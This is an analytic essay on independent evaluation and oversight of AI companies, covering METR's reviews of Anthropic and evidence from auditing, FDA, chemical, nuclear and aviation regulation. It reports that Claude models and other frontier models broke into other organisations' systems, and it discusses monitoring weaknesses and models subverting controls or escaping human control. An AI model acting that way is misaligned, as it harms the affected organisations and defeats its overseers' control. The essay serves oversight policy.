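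Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

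The reason for a "low" risk rating matters more than the rating itself, because readers need it to judge whether the rating will hold for later models. If a model is safe because it can't yet do much harm, that gives no reassurance about a more capable one the company trains later.

Anthropic had the power to block the reviewers' criticism but made no redactions, and the reviewers wrote that they did not change any conclusions during the company's check. This counts in Anthropic's favour, though the reviewers knew about this power when they wrote their first draft.

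Greater access led to more redactions. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had shared extensive private data for the assessment. According to the paper, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster.

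This reason is respectable, since a public guide to faster AI research could be dangerous, but it is also convenient for a company with competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know which parts they have to take on trust.

The private data revealed a gap in what Anthropic had told the public. In August the company had said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its private report gave a central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and said a higher figure was plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

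A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July.

Preparing for an outside review can also help a company find its own mistakes. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins by its Claude models. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff noticed that the search had missed some transcripts. These contained a fourth break-in, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic found this incident itself, but might not have done so without METR's request.

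METR has done similar work at OpenAI. A METR employee and a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the company's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

### Money, friends and continued access

METR does not charge AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Donors fund its work, and in the six months to August 2026 it raised commitments of about $71 million. This makes METR much harder for a company to pressure than an auditor that depends on fees. However, the free access is valuable, and it comes from the companies METR evaluates.

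The field is small, and people move between AI companies and the organisations that evaluate them. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had also worked at OpenAI. METR now assesses OpenAI, and Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. These careers explain why METR's staff understand frontier models so well, but they also mean that an evaluator may be judging former colleagues or a future employer.

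OpenAI's agreements include disclosure of conflicts and "cool off periods", which normally make people wait before moving between an overseer and the organisation it oversees. Such rules can cover job moves, but friendships are harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) praises this candour but argues that the ties would disqualify many METR employees under the standards for financial auditors.

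*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that other critics object to some evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have funded much of AI safety. These links might lead evaluators to exaggerate catastrophic risks, while friendships with company staff might lead them to play risks down. In its reviews, METR called the risk low and the evidence for that inadequate, which does not fit either suspicion very well.

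Gyges also argues that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, and that METR has too few people. After discovering the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. Six people each reading one a minute, eight hours a day for 250 days a year, would need more than 650 years to finish. Embedded evaluators therefore have to rely on automated searches, often with the company's tools, and on the company's staff to tell them where to look.

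Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, which answer part of the criticism because they don't let the company suppress a report once METR has written it. But no law stops Anthropic from ending METR's access afterwards, and the government institutes' voluntary agreements have the same weakness. Ending access would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection, but a company could also limit an evaluator without ending its access, by answering requests slowly or interpreting "sensitive" broadly.

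In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability".

### The comparison with bank examiners

In his promise, Amodei cited banking, where government examiners sometimes work inside the institutions they supervise. The physical arrangement is similar, but the legal position is very different. An American bank cannot choose its federal examiners or send them away. They can inspect its records and question its officers under oath, and anyone who corruptly obstructs them commits a crime. If the examiners find a dangerous practice, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove an executive.

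METR cannot force Anthropic to hand over a document or stop a training run. If Anthropic refuses to share a document, METR can say so in its report. If METR thinks a training run is unsafe, it can tell the company and perhaps the public.

The funding also differs, because national banks pay for their own supervision through compulsory fees, as brokers do with FINRA. Senior examiners must wait a year before taking a job with a bank they supervised.

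METR publishes its conclusions while there is still time to act on them, which is one advantage embedded evaluators have over bank examiners. Examiners' findings are normally secret, and the public may learn of them only after a bank has failed. Bank supervisors also may not use the legal powers they have. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

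### Proposals for law and standards

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would go furthest towards the banking model. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, which the news site Transformer published in December 2026. A new regulator in the Commerce Department could block dangerous models, and developers would be liable for unintended harm their models caused to third parties. The draft had one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

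Government evaluators would not need a company's invitation, but they would be as exposed to political pressure as the staff of CAISSI, the government's testing centre. A law could reduce this risk by giving non-profit evaluators the same right of access, so that neither a company nor an administration could silence everyone who had seen the evidence. This would be close to Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism, especially if the evaluators could go to court.

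Anthropic circulated its own bill in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. The bill would not have required evaluators to be licensed. The government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic agreed to rewrite a different part, which would have overridden some state laws.

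The argument for licensing evaluators is that companies would otherwise choose who evaluates them, as they do under the White House accord. A regulator could withdraw a licence from an evaluator that did careless work, which would give the others a reason to be thorough.

Licensing also has drawbacks. Very few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and a slow approval process might keep new ones out. An administration could refuse a licence to an evaluator whose findings it disliked. A narrower licence could set minimum rules on competence, shareholdings and disclosure, and evaluators could have the right to challenge a refusal in court.

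Someone would still have to decide what a good evaluation involves. Manheim, Martin and colleagues proposed an AI Audit Standards Board to do this in their 2024 paper *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*. They argue that publishing more standards could do harm, because inconsistent documents accumulate and soon go out of date. A permanent board would keep revising the methods, as similar bodies do in accounting and other industries. The board would also want auditors to examine the whole development process, which embedded evaluators are now starting to do.

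The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would do part of an audit board's job by deciding which auditors are qualified. But companies that help set those qualifications can exclude auditors they find difficult, so an audit board would need members and funding that the companies do not control.

Evaluators have begun to write their own rules. Transluce will record the conditions of its work at OpenAI using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or disprove in public reports. One claim in Apollo's OpenAI pilot is that models have not tried to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. A single confirmed attempt would disprove this claim, whereas a general promise to act responsibly is almost impossible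 to test.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies rarely make claims that anyone could cleanly test, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. An AI evaluator mostly has to offer a judgement, whereas an accountant can check a balance sheet against agreed rules.

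Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence, so that other researchers can dispute the judgement and develop better methods. Heavy redaction makes both harder. When Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's November assessment, outsiders also lost material they could have learned from to improve the next one.

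## Studies of whether joint oversight works

Embedded evaluators started work too recently for anyone to know whether they make AI companies safer. Other industries have used similar arrangements for decades, but even there the effects are hard to measure.

It is hard to tell whether joint oversight works, partly because companies usually choose whether to join. If careful companies join a safety programme and careless ones stay out, members will have fewer accidents even if the programme does nothing. Self-selection can also make a programme look less effective than it is, because a company with a bad record may join to repair its reputation. When every company in an industry belongs to the same body, researchers can only compare the industry with its own past, when much else was different too.

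Serious accidents are also rare. Suppose that six AI companies each have a 2% chance of a disaster in any year. The chance that none of them has one in five years is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. If a new oversight body halved the risk, the chance would rise to 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. Five years without a disaster would be more likely than not in either case, so it would be weak evidence that the body worked.

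Researchers avoid this problem by using data that can be collected often, such as pollution readings or committee votes. The most reliable studies assign the oversight at random so that companies cannot choose it, but only one of the studies below did so.

### Paying auditors from a common pool

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a shared pool for paying the auditors of factories in Gujarat, India, similar to the one Anthropic wants for its evaluators.

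Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had been required to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured the plant's pollution and reported to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200, which was less than it cost to take the readings properly, so some auditors were presumably making the numbers up.

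The experiment lasted two years and covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly placed half of the plants in each region under a new system with four parts:

- the plant had to accept an auditor picked at random;
- a central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the tests and a modest profit;
- staff from an independent technical agency came back unannounced to repeat some readings, each of which had a 20% chance of a re-check;
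- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the re-checks.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. Auditors often put the figure just below the limit, where it would attract little attention. According to a summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants emitted too many particulates, when the true share was 59%.

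The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement came from the auditors' incentives rather than from hiring more honest people. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual differences between plants. The dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, made most of the reductions.

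Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They found some evidence, though not from the random assignment, that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. The plants also had a strong reason to care about an honest report, because the regulator could close them or cut off their water and electricity.

The results are directly relevant to the White House accord, under which each AI company hires its own auditor, and to the planned Standards Authority, which would decide who is qualified to audit. Gujarat already certified auditors and limited how long they could serve a client, but these rules did not stop false reporting while the plants paid the auditors.

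However, the 29% figure can't be used to predict results for AI, because some AI evaluators take no fees. Pollution is also much easier to re-measure than a model's tendency to deceive people, so two honest evaluators could examine the same model and disagree.

A pool for AI would also need to re-check a larger share of audits. In Gujarat, each reading had a 20% chance of being repeated, so an auditor who falsified ten had an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one re-checked. An AI company may need only two audits a year, and at the same rate an auditor who skewed both would have a 36% chance of a re-check. The pool would have to pay for re-checks of most audits, and the second evaluator would need the same access as the first.

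### Drug advisers with ties to the manufacturer

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs, such as whether to approve them. Some experts have consulted for a drug's manufacturer or own its shares. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, compared the financial interests of 1,379 committee members with 15,739 votes they cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

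In the table, an odds ratio of 1.49 means that the odds of a favourable vote were 49% higher than for a member with no financial ties. The percentages come from The Incidental Economist's *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014), which gives members overall a 52% chance of voting favourably.

| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the drug |
|---|---|---|
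| Only to the drug's manufacturer | 1.49 | 63% |
| Sat on an advisory board for the manufacturer only | 4.97 | 84% |
| To the manufacturer and its competitors | 1.16, not statistically significant | No reliable difference |

Ties to several companies may do less harm because a member who profits from the drug's success may also profit from its failure, or because experts with several clients may depend less on any one of them. The study cannot show which explanation is right, or that money changed anyone's vote. A doctor who already thinks well of a drug is more likely to join its maker's advisory board, and would have voted for it anyway.

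A biased vote also matters less if the committee would have reached the same decision without it. Joseph Golek and James Cooper of George Mason University used share prices to compare FDA advisory committees' decisions with what investors had expected. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reports that committees with conflicted members made up most of the sample but accounted for only 42% of the approvals that surprised the market.

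This result does not rule out bias, because investors who knew that a committee had friendly members may have expected a friendly vote and not been surprised by it. Gaffney also points out that committees influence the FDA through their discussions, for example by suggesting a safety warning. Still, researchers writing in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2006 found only a weak link between conflicts and votes. On this evidence, conflicts probably sway some members but seldom reverse a committee's decision.

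The FDA's advisory committees have a good deal of influence, or at least tend to agree with the agency. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, found that 88% of the FDA's actions from 2010 to 2021 matched the committees' votes.

The finding about ties to several companies comes from committee votes on one company's product, where drug companies are rivals. For AI, it suggests that an evaluator who works with both OpenAI and Anthropic has less reason to favour either when judging a single model. The finding is easy to misapply to questions on which AI companies may all want the same answer, such as whether frontier developers should need a licence. If they do, an adviser with ties to five of them would not be neutral. The technology executives on the Homeland Security board were in this situation.

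FDA committees also include patient and consumer representatives, who resemble the civil-society members of AI bodies. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, at least one such representative was active in a group that took money from drug companies that year. At 11%, a representative's group took money from the company whose drug the committee was judging. Representatives often failed to disclose their links with these groups at the meeting.

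Kanter, who published the 2014 study as Pham-Kanter, did not test this time whether the money affected votes. The numbers are probably too low because some groups do not publish their donors. The funding also complicates a 2025 FDA reform, which, according to the FDA, limited the role of company employees on the committees and promised patients and caregivers a larger one. Removing an industry's employees does little for independence if their replacements come from charities the industry funds. AI bodies that add a non-profit member have the same problem.

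### The chemical industry's code without penalties

In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion of American chemical companies fell sharply during the 1980s, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable view of them. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which required every member to adopt codes containing more than 100 management practices, from planning for emergencies to continuing to reduce waste.

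The codes did not specify how much waste a company had to eliminate. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the results to the association. No outsider had to check the results. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member for persistent failures but had never done so.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested the programme with government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. The plants belonged to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

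King and Lenox found that dirtier companies were more likely to belong to the programme, and that members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when they used a stricter method, which follows each firm over time and removes lasting differences between firms. But very few firms joined or left after 1990, so this method had little data for estimating the effect of membership. The safest conclusion is that the study found no sign that the programme reduced pollution.

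The whole industry's toxic emissions fell by almost half over the period, so someone who looked only at that total could have reached the opposite conclusion. An AI standards body could make the same mistake by taking credit for safety improvements that companies outside it were making just as quickly.

Economists later studied 3,278 plants over a longer period, 1988 to 2001. To account for companies choosing whether to join, they used factors that influenced membership but should not have directly affected how much a plant polluted. They estimated that plants owned by members polluted 15.9% more than comparable plants outside the programme.

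The results for accidents were better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members instead reduced the estimate to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both estimates are encouraging, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on the method.

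The difference may arise because an explosion destroys a company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours. A voluntary industry body can help its members act in their own interest. If the same holds for AI, such bodies should do best on dangers that also hurt developers, such as attackers hijacking their products, and worst on harms that fall on other people.

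King believed that his study had helped to change the Responsible Care programme. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he wrote that a federal report credited the study with a direct role, and that successful programmes often use outsiders to check compliance. Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory from 2005.

Adding third-party certification to voluntary industry programs does not seem to have reduced pollution or accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions from 821 plants before and after certification was introduced and found no discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at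 1,136 facilities. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one.

The chemical companies generally hired their own certifiers, who mainly checked whether a company had the right management procedures. In Gujarat, by contrast, the plants could not choose their auditors, who measured the pollution itself. The AI accord is closer to the chemical industry's approach, because its auditors will assess companies' internal controls.

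A programme can also help an industry without changing what its members do. When one chemical company had an accident, its competitors suffered too. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that this harm to competitors grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the companies formed their self-regulatory body. Outsiders may have been right to think the other companies were safer, but the emissions studies leave open the possibility that the programme reassured people more than it protected them.

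### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

The American nuclear industry is the standard example of self-regulation that works. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its members must meet standards they helped write, and the industry gave INPO the authority to press individual companies for changes, according to a report by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator.

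INPO inspects each plant roughly every two years. The inspection team includes INPO staff and experienced people from other companies' plants, who watch the crews at work and know where operators tend to cut corners. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It discusses the results privately with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant is embarrassed in front of people whose opinion matters.

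INPO's ratings also affect what plant owners pay for insurance, because they insure their property through a jointly owned company that takes the ratings into account. Membership of INPO is formally voluntary, but Devanney, a blogger who much prefers INPO to the regulator, writes that it would be almost impossible for a plant outside INPO to get insurance.

Nuclear operators have another financial reason to watch each other. Under federal law, if one reactor causes damage that exceeds its own insurance, the owners of all the others have to contribute, and the maximum is more than $150 million per reactor. One AI company's failure can hurt the reputation of the others, but no law makes Google pay when OpenAI's model causes damage.

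The NRC backs up INPO with the power to fine an operator or shut a plant. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of INPO, called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time of King and Lenox's study, INPO had twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, and in one case the NRC inspected the plant itself and ordered a shutdown.

At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure worked much better after the regulator had closed the plant. INPO had criticised its management for years with little success. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to close after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a harsh assessment of its leaders, and the top executives soon left.

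INPO keeps its ratings and inspection reports secret, whereas FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records. Critical Mass, a campaign group linked to Ralph Nader, sued the NRC for INPO reports it held, but in 1992 a federal appeals court let the agency withhold them. Secrecy may make operators more willing to admit mistakes, but it also prevents people who live near a plant from finding out how its peers rate it, and outside researchers from checking whether ratings predict accidents.

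American power reactors have had a good safety record since 1979, with no other accident as serious as Three Mile Island. Plants also run much more reliably, and fewer breakdowns generally mean fewer chances for a serious accident. Plants produced about 56% of their potential output in 1980 and have usually produced more than 90% in recent years.

It is unclear how much of this is due to INPO. By a rough count, American reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years by the time of the accident and have run for at least 4,500 since. If the risk had never changed and exactly one accident was going to happen, it would have fallen in the first tenth of the record about one time in ten. The lack of a second accident is therefore weaker evidence of improvement than it seems. The gains in reliability are much too large to be luck, but they have several possible causes.

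*The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's main lobby group, NEI, gives INPO only part of the credit. It also mentions the operators' own safety culture, a strong independent regulator and a change in how the NRC sets its priorities. Every American operator belongs to INPO and answers to the NRC, so there is no comparison group that could separate the effects of the two organisations. They also work closely together, and jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety.

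An industry body and a government regulator can both miss the same danger. INPO's teams and NRC inspectors had been visiting the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio for years when workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

INPO would be hard to copy in AI. Most nuclear operators were local monopolies when they founded it, so they lost little by teaching each other. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and staff, and a peer inspector from Google would learn valuable secrets at Anthropic. There is also much less agreement about what a well-run AI laboratory looks like than about what a well-run nuclear plant looks like.

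The oil industry tried to copy INPO after BP's Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. William Reilly, a co-chairman of the presidential commission on the spill, said the commission might recommend a body based on INPO, in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010). The commission later warned against leaving such a body to the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group, but the institute set one up anyway. The companies behind the AI Standards Authority also lobby on the rules it would work under, and at first no regulator like the NRC would back it.

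### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

Governments sometimes let a company's own employees do the regulator's work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on staff at aircraft manufacturers to check designs on its behalf. They know the aircraft, and the FAA does not have to pay them. From 2009, under a new version of the system, Boeing selected and managed these employees itself. It had about 1,500 of them, supervised by an FAA office of about 45 people.

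Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a faulty sensor triggered new software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had made the software about four times as powerful during development, and key FAA engineers did not know this when they certified the plane.

After an 18-month investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported in September 2020 that a Boeing pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator test when the plane's flight-control software activated by mistake. The pilot judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but none of them told the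 agency.

Boeing paid the employees who were supposed to check the company's work, and it decided on their promotions. In Boeing's 2016 survey of these employees, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. This is some of the clearest evidence of how a conflict of interest affects people who are supposed to check their employer, although it covers how they felt and not how often they gave in.

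The case does not prove that delegation always fails. American airlines had an excellent safety record for years while the FAA relied on company staff, and many aircraft certified this way have flown without such a disaster. The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself. An AI regulator would face a similar shortage, as the European Union's AI Office already does.

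Congress kept delegation, but a law of December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts for it and lets it punish managers who interfere with those employees. These changes address the weaknesses the investigation found, but there is no good study yet of whether they work.

The internal safety teams that six AI companies promised the White House have less protection than Boeing's employees have now. The accord gives the teams no direct way to report to the government and no protection from retaliation by managers. MCAS also shows the danger of checking a system only once, because Boeing changed it after early assessments. AI developers change their models far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft.

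### AI companies' record on voluntary commitments

In AI, the best evidence so far is about whether companies keep their promises to governments. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 specific tests, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws. A company passed a test only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%.

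| Company | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

(The paper's text gives Adobe 37%, but its averages are correct only if Adobe scored 50%.)

The six highest-scoring companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the rest. This is the reverse of the pattern in Responsible Care, which attracted the dirtier chemical companies. But it does not show that the Forum improved its members' conduct, because they are mostly large companies that build their own frontier models, and they have more staff to write safety documents.

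Results varied even more by the type of promise.

| Promise | Result |
|---|---|
| Mark or trace AI-made audio and images | 92% on average |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 companies |
| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average |
| Protect model weights, the files that make up a model | 17% on average |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 |
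| Test for all the risks that the commitments list | 2 of 16 |
| Give trust and safety teams real authority | 2 of 16 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 of 16 |

The first result overstates how well the companies did, because those that make no audio or images passed automatically. The eight that do averaged 84%. The low score for protecting model weights may be too harsh, since a sensible company does not publish every detail of its security. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each passed two of the three tests in this area, so companies can evidently disclose something without helping thieves.

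The results on sharing information matter most for joint bodies. All 16 companies got credit for joining a forum because they belonged to the NIST consortium, but membership was easy to accept and committed them to very little. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies gave the government non-public information through the consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing such information, through their separate testing agreements.

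The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one commitment was to report publicly, so some companies may have kept the others in private. The commitments were also vaguely worded. Two researchers scored every test separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the team settled the rest by discussion. They gave credit for good steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, passed the test on protecting children because of its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

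Above all, nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. Every company passed the test of reporting what its models can do, but companies advertise their products' abilities anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on their progress after six months and say which actions they took because of the commitments.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would explain how the company would assess severe risks, which risks it would refuse to accept, and what it would do if a model came too close to posing those risks. More companies joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

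This promise was easier to check because it required companies to publish a document by a set date. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that campaigns for AI companies to keep their word, found that most of the original 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had fallen short on at least one part of it. By the following month, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed published frameworks from at least eleven companies, among them Meta and xAI. Both findings can be true because a company can publish a framework that leaves out something it promised. The Midas Project also had to judge how complete a framework has to be.

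No comparable scoring of either set of commitments appears to cover 2026, when the need for one became much clearer. OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest scores on the White House commitments, and both later disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. These disclosures do not make the scores worthless, because the two companies build some of the most capable models and disclose more than most of their competitors, so the public is more likely to hear about their failures. But a good score for publishing safety policies is a poor guarantee that the policies will contain a model.

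Some jurisdictions have since written part of the Seoul commitments into law. In California, a large developer that ignores its own safety framework now risks a financial penalty. Under the Seoul commitments, the risk was a poor rating from a campaign group.
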